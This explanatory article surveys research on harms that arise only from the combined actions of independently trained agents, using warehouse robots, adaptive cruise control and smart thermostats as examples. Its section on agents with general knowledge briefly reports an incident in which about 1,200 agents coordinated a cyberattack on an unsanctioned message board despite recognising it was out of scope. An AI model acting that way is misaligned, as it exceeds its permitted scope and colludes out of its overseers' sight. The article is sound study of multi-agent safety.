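# Negative side effects from the joint actions of independently trained agents

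## What a joint side effect is

A joint side effect is an unintended harm that arises from the combined actions of a group of agents. The harm lies outside the agents' tasks and is absent or negligible when each agent acts alone. An agent here is any system that chooses its own actions, such as a robot or a program that drives a car. A group can cause a joint side effect even if every agent does its own job well and passes every test its makers run on it.

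The usual example is a warehouse where robots carry shelves, some of them large, along routes that include a narrow corridor people also use. A person can get past one large shelf in the corridor, but two or more block the way. The example comes from Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), *Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, a preprint that appeared at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025 as *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*.

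The joint penalty is a single number for the side effects of the whole group at a given moment. Suppose there are three robots, and the penalty is 0 while at most one large shelf is in the corridor, 10 with two and 15 with three. These values are invented, with a smaller increase for the third shelf because two already close the corridor. Rustagi and Saisubramanian use a penalty that also rises more slowly as more robots are involved, reasoning that it hardly matters whether ten robots block a corridor or eleven.

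### Agents, policies and independent tasks

Researchers usually describe such a robot with a Markov decision process, or MDP. A state describes the parts of the robot's situation that matter for its task, such as its location, the size of the shelf it is carrying, and how far the delivery has progressed. In each state, the robot can take certain actions, such as moving or putting the shelf down. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A reward is a number attached to each step, such as a small penalty for every second that passes and a large gain on delivery. A policy assigns an action to every state, and solving the MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward.

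A decentralised MDP, or Dec-MDP, extends the MDP to several agents. The joint state lists the states of all the agents, the joint action lists their actions, and the joint policy contains one policy for each agent. In general, what happens to one agent may depend on what all the others do, which makes the best joint policy very hard to find. The problem is NEXP-complete, which implies that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

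The warehouse tasks escape this difficulty because of an assumption called independence of transitions and rewards. For two robots, with states s₁ and s₂ and actions a₁ and a₂, independence of transitions means that

Pr(s₁′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂, s₂′) = Pr(s₁′ | s₁, a₁),

and likewise for robot 2. In words, where robot 1 ends up depends only on where robot 1 was and what it did. Independence of rewards means that the total reward is a plain sum, R₁(s₁, a₁) + R₂(s₂, a₂), with each term about one robot. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, a paper that first came out in 2004, point out that if the agents' observations are independent as well, and together reveal the whole state, then the group problem is equivalent to n separate MDPs. One solves each by itself and puts the solutions side by side. So a developer can leave the other robots out of the model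 altogether and lose nothing, as far as the shelves are concerned. The result is the robot's naive policy: the policy computed for its own task before anyone considered joint side effects.

Goldman and Zilberstein also give a case where independence fails. Two rovers on opposite sides of the same obstacle both try to push it, so the position of each depends on the action of the other. A narrow corridor may be similar, because two large shelves that leave no room for a person may well leave little room for each other, and then one robot would slow the other down. The model simplifies this by letting the robots pass as though each were alone.

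Unlike the task rewards, the joint penalty cannot be split into a sum of separate penalties, one for each robot. Each separate penalty would depend only on whether that robot has a large shelf in the corridor. The joint penalty is 0 when the corridor is empty and also when only one robot's shelf is in it, so each robot's own penalty would have to be the same whether or not its shelf was there. The sum of the three would then always be 0, but the joint penalty for two shelves is 10. Any penalty that depends on one robot's state alone can therefore only approximate the joint one.

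The robots' movements are still independent, and only the penalty links them. *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) describes this class of problem, in which agents have independent transitions and a global reward that depends on all of their histories.

### From one agent to several

Work on side effects began with single agents. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines a negative side effect as an undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended ones. Its main example is a self-driving car that obeys the traffic rules and yields to pedestrians, but drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement. This is the best policy for a car that minimises travel time, because its model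 does not include splashing pedestrians.

That survey ends with a list of open questions, the first of which concerns settings with several agents. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggested that one agent might be able to undo the side effects of another. They also wrote that if a person can only report that the agents together did something bad, one needs a way to identify precisely the agent whose actions caused it. Their wording implies that such an agent exists, but in the corridor there is none, because taking away either of the two large shelves removes the whole harm.

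An early extension to several agents still measured side effects one agent at a time. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) lets a designer make small changes to the surroundings, such as filling potholes. It scores a change by adding up how much it reduces each actor's side effects and subtracting its cost. This works for potholes because every car that hits one at speed gives its passenger a bumpy ride, whether or not there are other cars. In the corridor, the sum of the robots' harms, each computed separately, would be zero before and after any change, so widening the corridor would appear to have a cost and no benefit.

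Harm that arises only from agents' joint actions became a subject of its own in 2024. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) considers agents whose policies have no side effects in isolation but do in combination. In one example, robots push boxes in separate areas, so they can't collide, but certain floors make a loud noise when neighbouring robots push at the same time. In another, painting robots work alongside people, and more than one robot in a narrow corridor causes congestion, with a penalty of 5, or 10 if a person is nearby. Rustagi and Saisubramanian describe the problem in nearly the same way, and their poster for the work summarizes it as "Unanticipated, undesirable consequences of multiple agents acting together".

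Both papers come with explicit assumptions, and these decide quite a lot about what counts.

Agents that cause a joint side effect do little or no harm when acting alone. Choudhury and colleagues allow no harm at all, while Rustagi and Saisubramanian allow a negligible amount. This condition excludes a robot that scratches the wall on every trip. A hundred such robots cause a hundred single-agent side effects, and fixing one robot removes its share of the damage. Rustagi and Saisubramanian don't specify how small "negligible" has to be, and the harm from one robot in their own simulations seems larger than the word suggests. Their penalty is based on log(αN + 1), where N is the number of robots concerned and α is a positive constant. Because this function rises fastest at the start, a single robot always incurs more than half the penalty of two. The running example's penalties of 0, 10 and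 15 also level off, but there the first shelf incurs no penalty.

The agents do not know about the joint harm beforehand. They learn of it only from a side-effect monitor, a person or system that observes all the agents and reports the joint penalty. The definition therefore excludes a case where the warehouse's designers foresaw the blocked corridor and had already programmed a limit of one large shelf.

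The harm is undesirable but not catastrophic. This includes making a worker wait, but not crushing a worker between two shelves or blocking a corridor that serves as the fire exit. The restriction matters because both papers put the agents' tasks first and reduce side effects only as far as that priority allows. Hardly anyone would accept this order of priorities where lives are at stake, so the methods shouldn't be applied to dangerous cases without changing it.

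Rustagi and Saisubramanian add that the harm does not interfere with the tasks. This excludes collisions and traffic jams among the robots, which would delay deliveries. The remaining harms are harder to notice, since an operator who watches only delivery times will see nothing wrong in the corridor. Saisubramanian and colleagues had already observed that a single agent's side effects are relatively easy to identify when they stop a task, but difficult to identify at design time when they leave it unaffected.

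Choudhury and colleagues set two further conditions. One is that the harm must follow immediately from the agents' joint action in a given state. This excludes harm that is delayed or builds up, such as a floor cracking after months of heavy traffic. Rustagi and Saisubramanian do not list this condition, but they compute the penalty from the current joint state, which has much the same effect. Adding a running count of the floor's wear to the state would make the harm immediate again, but someone would first have to think of the wear, and the number of states would grow.

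The other condition is that only small subgroups of agents interact to cause the harm, so the joint penalty is a sum with one term per subgroup. Noise between neighbouring rooms fits this condition well. A building-wide power failure caused by forty robots recharging at once, with no smaller group responsible, would not fit it.

### Running the agents alone and together

The definition suggests a test for joint side effects. An evaluator first runs each agent alone in the shared space, with the policy it will have when deployed, and records the harm. The evaluator then runs all the agents together, with the same policies, tasks and surroundings, and records the harm again. Harm that is negligible in every solo run but appreciable in the joint run is a joint side effect. In the warehouse, the harm is 0 in each of the three solo runs, and 10 or 15 in the joint run whenever large shelves meet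 in the corridor.

Real agents may cause some harm alone and more together. For example, a robot might occasionally leave its shelf askew, so that the shelf blocks the corridor by itself. We can then add up the harm from running each agent alone and compare the sum with the harm from running them together. The sum measures ordinary single-agent side effects, and any harm beyond it is a joint side effect.

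A short run of the agents together may not reveal a joint side effect. Suppose each of the three robots has a large shelf in the corridor a tenth of the time, independently of the others. Then exactly two shelves are there 2.7 per cent of the time and all three 0.1 per cent, which gives an average penalty of 0.285 at any moment. Twenty spot checks at unrelated moments would have about a 57 per cent chance of finding the corridor open every time. The comparison should therefore be between average penalties over long runs.

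Testing each agent alone, however thoroughly, cannot replace a joint run for harms of this kind. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a formal argument for a related case, in which the danger is that agents reach a forbidden capability. Two agents that cannot reach it separately may reach it together, because it requires several capabilities at once. The counterexample uses only three capabilities and one dependency that requires two of them together. The paper concludes that checking components separately and then combining them gives no formal guarantee about the whole, however carefully one designs them. The theorem is about capabilities rather than penalties, but the corridor harm has the same structure because it requires two large shelves, and a run with one robot can supply only one.

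### Failed teamwork, conflict and collusion

Joint side effects are easy to confuse with other failures in groups of agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) similarly excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. Among the remaining risks, it distinguishes three kinds of failure based on the agents' objectives and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

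Miscoordination happens when agents have the same objective but fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues demonstrate it with two language models that had to make way for emergency vehicles. They trained one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Those failures were failures to meet the models' objective, whereas the warehouse robots do everything their objectives contain.

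Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any outcome among agents with partly different objectives in which at least one agent could do better without another doing worse. For example, agents that share a lake might fish it empty and leave themselves with less. This cannot happen in the warehouse, at least under the independence assumption, because each robot already gets the best result that its own task allows. The person in the corridor is the one who loses out, and none of the robots' rewards include that person's convenience.

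Collusion is unwanted cooperation at somebody else's expense, as when sellers keep prices high together. It is more like the corridor example, because the harm falls on an outsider. It can also be unintended. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems may learn to collude simply because it is profitable, without their developers intending it. The difference is that colluders profit from each other's actions. A colluding seller earns more because the other seller also keeps its prices high, and would earn less if the other began to undercut it. A robot gains nothing from the second shelf in the corridor, and its deliveries would take just as long if the other robots were not there.

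The distinction between a joint side effect and failed teamwork is less firm than the other two, because it depends on what objectives the agents were given. If the warehouse operator had given all three robots the shared objective "deliver the shelves and keep the corridor open", the same two shelves in the corridor would count as failed teamwork.

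## Why agents trained alone cannot foresee joint side effects

Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that their robots have no knowledge of joint side effects. This assumption holds for robots trained alone, which cannot learn about the harm however long they train, because solo training contains no information about it.

A robot trained alone may fail to foresee a joint side effect because its model lacks a variable on which the harm depends (a variable gap), its training data contain no other agents (a data gap), or its reward has no term for the harm (a reward gap). Closing one of these gaps does not close the others.

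### Closing one gap at a time

Choudhury and colleagues describe box-pushing robots that make a loud noise when neighbours push at the same time on certain floors. A robot whose state contains only its position and whether it is pushing a box has no general way to distinguish these floors from quiet ones. It could at most memorise positions, which would not help in a different building.

An experiment with a single robot shows how much such a variable matters. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, simulated a robot that had to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Pushing it over one type of surface, such as a rug that gets dirty, incurred a penalty of 10, and pushing it over another type incurred 5. A program learned to predict the penalty from feedback on some of the robot's actions, and the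 robot then planned its route again using the prediction. This worked well when the program could use the type of surface, but less well when the robot's state omitted it, because the same action in what looked like the same state sometimes incurred a penalty and sometimes didn't. The same problem arose with a simulated car whose state included its speed but not puddles or pedestrians.

Suppose a fifth of the sampled pushes crossed the rug, at a penalty of 10 each, and the rest crossed bare floor, at no penalty. If the robot's model leaves out the surface, its best prediction is the average, a penalty of 2 for every push. Adding the same penalty to every push still makes the robot prefer the route with the fewest pushes, which goes straight over the rug. The feedback supplied the penalty missing from the robot's reward, but the robot can't use it to avoid the rug without representing the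 surface.

The missing variable may be the smallest of the three gaps in the warehouse example. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's simulated robots already have one variable for the size of their shelf and another for whether they are in a narrow corridor. We could add a count of the other large shelves in the corridor. But the count would always be zero when a robot trains alone, and the delivery reward wouldn't depend on it anyway, so the robot would have no reason to change its policy.

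Closing only the data gap doesn't help either. Suppose the three robots train together, each with its own delivery reward. They now have plenty of experience with two large shelves in the corridor. But because transitions and rewards are independent, a second shelf doesn't change how long a robot's delivery takes or how much reward it receives. The robot's sensors might even record a person waiting at the end of the corridor, but that would not be enough, because the robot would also have to recognise the wait as unwanted. A 2020 survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues gives the example of a robot that can observe the scratch it made on a wall but may not be aware that the scratch is undesirable.

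Finally, a designer might write the penalty of 10 into the reward but still train each robot alone. Two large shelves would never be in the corridor at the same time during training, so the penalty would be zero at every step and the robot would learn the same policy as before. A robot that plans from a model, instead of learning from trial runs, would have the penalty in its model, but it would need to know where the other shelves are to calculate it.

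### Two warehouses that one robot cannot tell apart

The data gap is the hardest to get around because more solo training does nothing to close it. Suppose two warehouses are identical, including their robot movements and delivery rewards, except for one penalty. Two large shelves in the corridor incur the usual joint penalty of 10 in the first warehouse but none in the second, perhaps because people there have another way through.

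Consider what a robot records while it trains alone. Write s(0), a(0), s(1), a(1) and so on for its successive states and actions. The probability of any particular record is a product:

Pr(record) = Pr(s(0)) × Pr(a(0) | s(0)) × Pr(s(1) | s(0), a(0)) × Pr(a(1) | record so far) × …

The training set-up determines the probability of the starting state, the learning program determines the probability of each action given the record so far, and the transition function determines the probability of each next state. The probability of a whole record is the product of these probabilities. They are all the same in both warehouses, and so are the rewards, which depend only on the robot's own states and actions. Because the joint penalty does not enter the product, every possible record has the same probability in both warehouses.

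The policy the robot learns depends only on this record, and perhaps on random numbers the learning program draws. If the records have the same distribution in both warehouses, so do the policies. The robot is then as likely to learn to drive large shelves through the corridor in the warehouse where this is harmful as in the one where it is harmless.

More solo data cannot help an agent tell the two warehouses apart. Data usually reduce uncertainty because observations are, on average, more probable under the truth than under the alternatives. But each solo trip is equally probable in both warehouses, so even ten million trips provide no evidence either way. A device that reported the joint penalty during solo training would not help either, since it would read zero in both.

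Being careful everywhere does not solve the problem, because the robot then takes needless detours in the harmless warehouse. Suppose that a detour around the corridor lowers the robot's reward by 1 unit per trip, and that going through the corridor in the harmful warehouse adds an average joint penalty of 3 units on the same scale, given what the other robots do. Compared with the best choice in each warehouse, a robot that takes the detour with probability q loses 2(1 − q) per trip in the harmful warehouse and q in the harmless one. The larger of these losses is smallest at q = 2/3, where both equal 2/3, and no method that uses only solo data can guarantee less. A robot that maximises its delivery reward will set q to zero, since the detour only slows its deliveries.

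The argument doesn't apply to single-agent side effects, which a robot can learn about alone. Saisubramanian and colleagues had a box-pushing robot explore in a simulator that returned the penalty. The robot chose a random action with a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and in each case it learned about the harm in a reasonable number of trial runs. Once the robot crosses the rug, its record in a room where the rug gets dirty differs from its record in a room where it doesn't. In the warehouse, a lone robot may never encounter a second shelf, even if it tries every action in every location.

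The argument also holds when a single shelf does some harm. Suppose one large shelf in the corridor incurs a penalty of 1 in both warehouses, while two shelves incur a penalty of 2 in one warehouse and 10 in the other. A robot that receives penalty readings in solo training can learn the penalty for one shelf, but not whether the penalty for two is 2 or 10.

The argument no longer holds if anything other than solo data affects the policy. For example, a designer who already knows that people use the corridor can give the robot a rule before its first trip. Data from runs with other agents can also distinguish the two warehouses, which differ once two large shelves are in the corridor, but these data must include the harm itself or something that varies with it. After deployment, a side-effect monitor can provide feedback by reporting the joint penalty.

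### Why designers leave the other agents out

Leaving these gaps in a model is usually sensible. Saisubramanian and colleagues write that designers typically make sure a model contains what its task needs, and that some details unrelated to the task are inevitably left out. They attribute these omissions partly to two old problems in AI. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions an action needs to have its expected result, and the ramification problem is that nobody can list all of an action's consequences.

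A robot carrying a shelf wears down the floor, makes noise, blocks light and stirs up dust. Almost none of these effects matter to anyone, and the ones that do vary between deployments. In another simulation by Rustagi and Saisubramanian, underwater robots collect chemical samples, and the harm depends on whether several of them are close to coral. In a third, kitchen robots make soup, and the harm depends on how close the ingredients are to a garbage bin. A designer who doesn't yet know which harm to look for has no good way to choose which variables to add.

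Modeling each robot separately also takes far less computation. If each robot has 1,000 states, three separate models have 3,000 states in total, while a joint model has 1,000³, or a billion. Rustagi and Saisubramanian ran simulations with 100 robots. At 1,000 states per robot, a joint model would have 10³⁰⁰ states. Because the tasks are independent, the larger model would not improve the robots' deliveries.

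A robot's designer often doesn't know where it will work or what will be around it. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues gives three reasons why an agent may lack prior knowledge of its side effects: the effects are hard to identify in advance, the place of deployment may differ from the place of training, and people's preferences are hard to encode and vary between individuals and cultures. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that the survey says emerged only after deployment in Asia. The place of deployment may also differ in which other agents are present. A manufacturer may sell the same robot to a warehouse that needs just one and to another that already has forty from other makers, and no single model of the other robots would suit both warehouses.

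### Knowing that the others exist

Even if the designer tells the robot that two others share the building, it still needs their policies to estimate how often the robots will block the corridor together. Suppose each of the others has a large shelf in the corridor a tenth of the time. If they move independently, the chance that at least one of those shelves is there when the robot arrives is 19 per cent. If all three robots set off whenever a lorry pulls in, the chance could be close to 100 per cent, and if they work separate shifts it is zero. The robot therefore cannot work out the chance from the number of robots, even with the share of time that each one spends in the corridor.

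Even with complete copies of the others' policies, the robot would not know the effect of their combined actions. It could simulate the whole group and work out how likely each arrangement of the shelves is at any moment. But the harmful warehouse and the harmless one could contain the same three robots with the same three policies, so the simulation would produce the same result for both. Two shelves in the corridor carry a penalty of 10 in one warehouse and none in the other, and only someone who knows about the people in the corridor can supply that information.

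### Proofs that safe parts can form an unsafe whole

Two preprints from 2026 give formal proofs that a group of agents can be unsafe even when each agent is safe alone. One is *Safety is Non-Compositional*, by Cosimo Spera of Minerva CQ. A provisional patent covers its methods, so the paper has a commercial interest behind it, but the central proof is short enough for anyone to check.

Spera represents an agent as a set of capabilities, with rules that specify which capabilities together enable another. The closure of a set is everything reachable from it by applying the rules until nothing new appears, and a set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. In the earlier three-capability counterexample, f is forbidden, and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together enable f. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each their own closure, so an agent with only one of these capabilities is safe. The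 closure of {u₁, u₂} is {u₁, u₂, f}, so the two agents together are unsafe. This could not happen if every rule had a single prerequisite, because at least one of the agents could then reach each capability in the pair's closure alone.

Spera concedes that the mathematical observation is not new, and notes that security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine capabilities. The joint result is still predictable, because anyone with the full list of rules can pool the capabilities and compute the closure quickly. But checks on separate agents never trigger the rule. If we delete it from the example, both checks give the same results, just as solo training gives the same records in both warehouses.

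Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a stronger result about agents that can send each other numbers and run programs, some of them dangerous. For each number k, they define a sender αₖ, which sends k to its partner and stops, and a receiver βₖ, which runs a dangerous program if it receives k and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone, since a sender never runs a program and a receiver without a partner never receives a number. A sender αᵢ and a receiver βⱼ are unsafe together exactly when i = j.

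It follows that no list of approved agents can identify the safe pairs, whatever tests an agent has to pass to get on it. Suppose a pair were safe exactly when both its members were on the list. The pair α₁ and β₂ is safe, and so is the pair α₂ and β₁, so all four agents must be on the list. But α₁ and β₁ are unsafe together, which contradicts the assumption. A stricter list could leave out every receiver and so admit no dangerous pair of this kind, but it would also reject harmless pairs.

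The same reasoning applies to the corridor robots, even though they exchange no messages. Suppose one policy takes a large shelf through the corridor at nine o'clock and another always takes the long way round. Two robots do no joint harm if one follows the corridor policy and the other follows the detour policy, so both policies have to be on the list. Two robots that both follow the corridor policy should then be harmless too, but they block the corridor.

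A group can also be much harder to check than its members. Franco and Gershenson construct groups in which each agent is a small fixed table that one can check completely in constant time, while deciding whether the group is safe is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists generally expect such problems to take exponential time in the worst case. So an agent with full descriptions of the other agents might still be unable to work out what they will do together. The corridor robots are an easier case because their movements are independent.

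These proofs show that the failure is possible, but not how often it occurs. *Safety is Non-Compositional* reports that 42.6 per cent of 900 sequences of tool use, from two public benchmarks, contained a step that needed several earlier ones together, but this figure counts dependencies between tools, not harms. Both papers also deal with forbidden capabilities or dangerous programs, where a single occurrence counts as a failure. A blocked corridor is a nuisance, and how much it matters depends on how often it happens.

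### Agents with general knowledge

The argument about the two warehouses assumes an agent that starts out with no relevant knowledge. Many agents now run on language models, which have trained on a great deal of text about crowded corridors, traffic jams and overloaded power supplies. Before its first trip, such an agent could guess that two large shelves might block a corridor, so the argument largely fails for familiar harms. Saisubramanian and colleagues noted in their 2020 survey that an agent which must identify side effects on its own needs "more complex general knowledge about the open world".

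The emergency-vehicle simulations of Hammond and colleagues give the objection some support, since two language models without special training nearly always cleared a path. Training the models separately in different driving conventions undid this, so specialised training can cancel the benefit of general knowledge. These were failures at a shared task, though, and general knowledge may not help to the same extent with side effects.

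General knowledge doesn't include local facts. An agent that knows corridors get crowded may still not know whether people use this one, when the other robots will arrive, or how much the operator minds. Its general knowledge fits both the harmful warehouse and the harmless one, so at best it has a reasonable prior probability of being in the harmful one. It can act on that probability by taking the detour, which is worthwhile under the figures given earlier if the probability is above one third. But solo trips will never change the probability, because each trip is equally likely in both warehouses. The operator could put the local facts into the agent's instructions, but would have to notice them first.

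General knowledge is least useful for combinations that nobody has written about, such as a sender and a receiver that happen to share a number. It may also lead several agents to the same conclusion at the same time. If three robots all avoid a corridor out of consideration for the people in it and choose the same alternative route, they may block that route instead.

There is also a reward gap, because an agent that knows about crowding may still have no reason to act on it if its only objective is to deliver shelves. Developers train many language models to avoid harm in general, which narrows this gap, but recognising a problem doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid it. Franco and Gershenson discuss a hacking incident in which around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Agents used the board to coordinate a cyberattack, even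 though they recognised that the activity was out of scope. This was an attack rather than a side effect, and unlike the corridor robots, the agents influenced one another through messages.

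## Cases among cars, heating systems and language-model agents

The side effects described so far come mostly from simulated robots, invented examples and formal proofs. Evidence also comes from real cars with adaptive cruise control, real homes with smart thermostats, and tests of pairs of language-model agents that write code for the same program. In all three cases, units that do well separately can do badly as a group, though none meets every condition of the definition.

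### Cruise control in a line of cars

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a car at the speed its driver has chosen and slows it when it comes up behind a slower car. If the car in front slows a little, the ACC car slows too, and soon both are driving at the same speed with a suitable gap between them. A line of ACC cars is string stable if a change of speed at the front shrinks on its way to the back, and string unstable if some changes grow instead.

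Suppose the first car slows by 6 mph, and each following car slows by a fifth more than the one ahead of it. The second car slows by 7.2 mph, the third by 8.6, the fourth by 10.4 and the eighth by 21.5. If each car instead slowed by a tenth less than the one ahead, the eighth would slow by only 2.9 mph. Someone who watched only the first two cars would see a difference of less than 2 mph between the good design and the bad one.

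Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles of driving. In most of the tests, one car with ACC followed a lead car that drove a fixed pattern of speeds, such as alternating between 55 and 49 mph and holding each for at least 30 seconds. The researchers had no access to the manufacturers' programs, so they fitted an equation to each car's behaviour:

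acceleration = k₁ × (s − η − T × v) + k₂ × (u − v)

Here s is the gap to the car in front, u is that car's speed, and v is the follower's speed. The follower aims for a gap of η metres plus the distance it covers in T seconds. The first term corrects an error in the gap, the second corrects a difference in speed, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car responds to each. In the fitted equations, the measurements of s and u reach the controller 0.15 to 1 second late.

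The equation has no term for the car behind. The real programs may contain more than the equation does, but the equation reproduces the recorded speeds fairly well without one.

One can work out from the equation when a line of cars is string stable. Let the leader's speed rise and fall regularly, at a rate of ω radians per second. If we ignore the delay, the square of the ratio between the follower's swing in speed and the leader's is

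(k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁T + k₂)²ω²).

This is at most 1 at every rate only if k₁T² + 2k₂T is at least 2. The fitted values for the seven cars give sums between 0.30 and 0.89 across their closest and widest following settings. A delay makes the condition harder to meet. Gunter and colleagues included the delay in a numerical analysis and judged all seven cars string unstable at both settings.

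An unstable line of cars can still damp some disturbances. For one of the cars at its closest setting, the fitted values (this time with the delay) imply that a swing in speed that repeats about every 35 seconds grows by about 28 per cent at each car, while one that repeats in under 19 seconds shrinks. This helps to explain why Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found the ACC of a 2015 luxury electric car string unstable, even though moderately long lines of these cars damped some disturbances in their simulations.

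One of the 2018 tests used a real line of eight cars. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and seven identical cars followed it with ACC at the closest setting. Each of them braked harder than the one ahead. The last car fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC works, and the system handed control back to the driver. The slowdown had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average of about 23 per cent per car. A simulation with the fitted equation had produced a slowdown of only 21 mph, so the equation seems to understate the problem.

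Comparing separate pairs of cars with a line of cars gives a rough idea of how much of this is a joint effect. At 23 per cent per car, a single follower adds about 1.4 mph to its leader's slowdown, so seven separate pairs would add a little under 10 mph in total. The seven cars following in a line added 19 mph.

The case departs from the definition in how the harm comes about. Warehouse robots with large shelves can block a corridor without affecting one another, but ACC cars cause a traffic wave because each reacts to the one ahead, so their transitions are not independent. Some of the harm also affects the cars' own task, since the last driver lost the use of the cruise control. The harm to traffic further back fits the definition best. Drivers there may end up in a phantom jam, a traffic jam with no visible cause.

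The harm also may not always be minor. In some of the simulations, the gap between two cars shrank to zero. Gunter and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean real cars would collide, because real cars have emergency braking, which the simulations left out.

The manufacturers could have known about the problem. Engineers had been studying cruise control and the stability of traffic since at least the 1990s, and they had published string-stable designs. Gunter and colleagues don't explain why the cars on sale didn't use these designs, but one possible reason is comfort. With a time gap of one second and k₁ at 0.05, a car would need a k₂ of about 0.98, nearly three times the highest fitted value, to meet the condition above. It would then respond much more sharply to every change of speed ahead, which passengers might find uncomfortable.

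How bad this is for traffic depends on what ACC replaces. Human drivers cause phantom jams too, and Gunter and colleagues caution that these systems may still amplify disturbances less than people do, though they left that comparison for later work. They used only one model in the eight-car test, at its closest setting. In simulation, the widest setting made disturbances grow more slowly for most of the cars, and the models differed a good deal. Lines of one mid-size SUV lost their cruise control once they were longer than four cars, while lines of fifteen hybrid hatchbacks of one model kept theirs. Ordinary traffic mixes models, settings and human drivers, so a line of seven identical cars is close to a worst case. The results are for cars from 2018 and don't show how newer ones behave.

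### Thermostats that warm their houses at the same hour

Many smart thermostats save energy with a night setback, letting the house cool while people sleep and warming it again before they wake. The heating then has to run at high output for a while each morning, and the neighbours' heating may be doing so at the same time.

Zachary Lee and Max Zhang of Cornell University studied this in *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022), using data donated by owners of Ecobee thermostats. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that they found an average morning peak in heating demand 40 per cent higher than earlier estimates. They attributed the higher peak to heating systems warming homes back up after thermostats had automatically lowered the temperature overnight, which earlier studies had not taken into account.

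The 40 per cent figure comes from comparing these homes with earlier estimates made by other methods, not from measuring the same homes with and without a smart thermostat, so some of the difference could reflect the homes or the people who donated data. The figure is also for heating demand, much of which does not yet fall on the electricity grid. Zhang told Utility Dive that he was not claiming the problem already existed, because heat pumps were still relatively rare, but that he expected it to arrive as more homes switched to electric heating.

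Shared schedules can also synchronize heating systems over minutes instead of hours. A thermostat turns a heat pump on when the room falls slightly below its target temperature and off when it rises slightly above. If 1,000 heat pumps each draw 3 kilowatts and run a third of the time, with unrelated cycles, about 333 are running at any moment, and the number nearly always stays between 290 and 380. Their total demand is close to 1 megawatt.

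Now suppose every thermostat raises its target by one degree at six o'clock. All the rooms are then too cold, so all the pumps start and demand jumps to 3 megawatts. If the houses are similar, their rooms will also reach the new target at about the same time and the pumps will switch off together. Demand then swings up and down until differences between the houses cause the pumps to switch at different times.

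Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013), in *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, describe these oscillations in air conditioners and heat pumps enrolled in a scheme to help the grid. An operator broadcasts a small change of target temperature to all of them, which raises or lowers their total consumption with little effect on comfort. Because they all receive the change at once, their on-off cycles synchronize, so the side effect comes from a command meant to make demand easier to manage.

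Thermostats satisfy the independence assumption much better than cars do. The temperature in one house doesn't depend on when the heat pump next door starts, and usually the heating bill doesn't either. A designer could model each house separately and find the best schedule for its comfort and energy use. The model would leave out when other houses start heating and any limit on the local grid's capacity.

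Total electricity demand is the sum of what each house uses, but the harm from that demand need not add up the same way. Suppose the local transformer can carry 2 megawatts. With 333 pumps running there is no overload, and one more pump makes no difference. With all 1,000 running, the transformer is 1 megawatt over its limit. Whether a given pump adds to the overload therefore depends on how many others are on, just as the harm from one large shelf in the corridor depends on the other shelves.

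However, it takes 667 pumps to exceed the limit, so such an overload does not meet the small-subgroup condition that Choudhury and colleagues set in 2024.

Zhang was less worried about overloads of this kind than about when the demand occurs. He said that precisely synchronised heat pumps can cause trouble on small distribution systems, including the one for Cornell's graduate housing, but that a random delay at start-up prevents this. He worried more that demand rises in the morning, when solar panels produce little, so fossil fuels fill the gap.

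Much of the harm from burning extra fuel is an ordinary single-agent side effect. A house that warms up before sunrise adds a little to the fuel burned whatever its neighbours do, and a thousand such houses add roughly a thousand times as much. The harm becomes a joint side effect only where it grows faster than the number of houses, for instance if their combined peak demand forces a utility to start an older, dirtier power station.

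Later field data show that many people leave their thermostats on the factory schedules. Méndez, Meier and colleagues, in *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, examined records from 1,263 Californian homes between 2017 and 2025, chosen to represent a larger set of 15,521. The three factory schedules, named Home, Sleep and Away, accounted for 94.3 per cent of all recorded hours. The largest group, 63.4 per cent of homes, used only these schedules, and its temperature settings did not drift over the nine years. The researchers take this to mean that people set up the thermostat at installation and never changed the setup.

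If most owners never change a default, a manufacturer's choice of schedule can affect a whole region. But the same data show little sign of a morning peak. In the largest group, the typical indoor temperature was about 72°F during Home hours and 70°F during Sleep hours, even though the thermostats allowed the rooms to cool to 67 or 68°F. Méndez and colleagues think the buildings held their heat overnight, and a house that has barely cooled needs little warming in the morning. Only two small groups, together about 5 per cent of homes, had a temperature setting or room temperature that fell by 5 to 7°F at night. Homes may also start their Sleep schedules at different hours.

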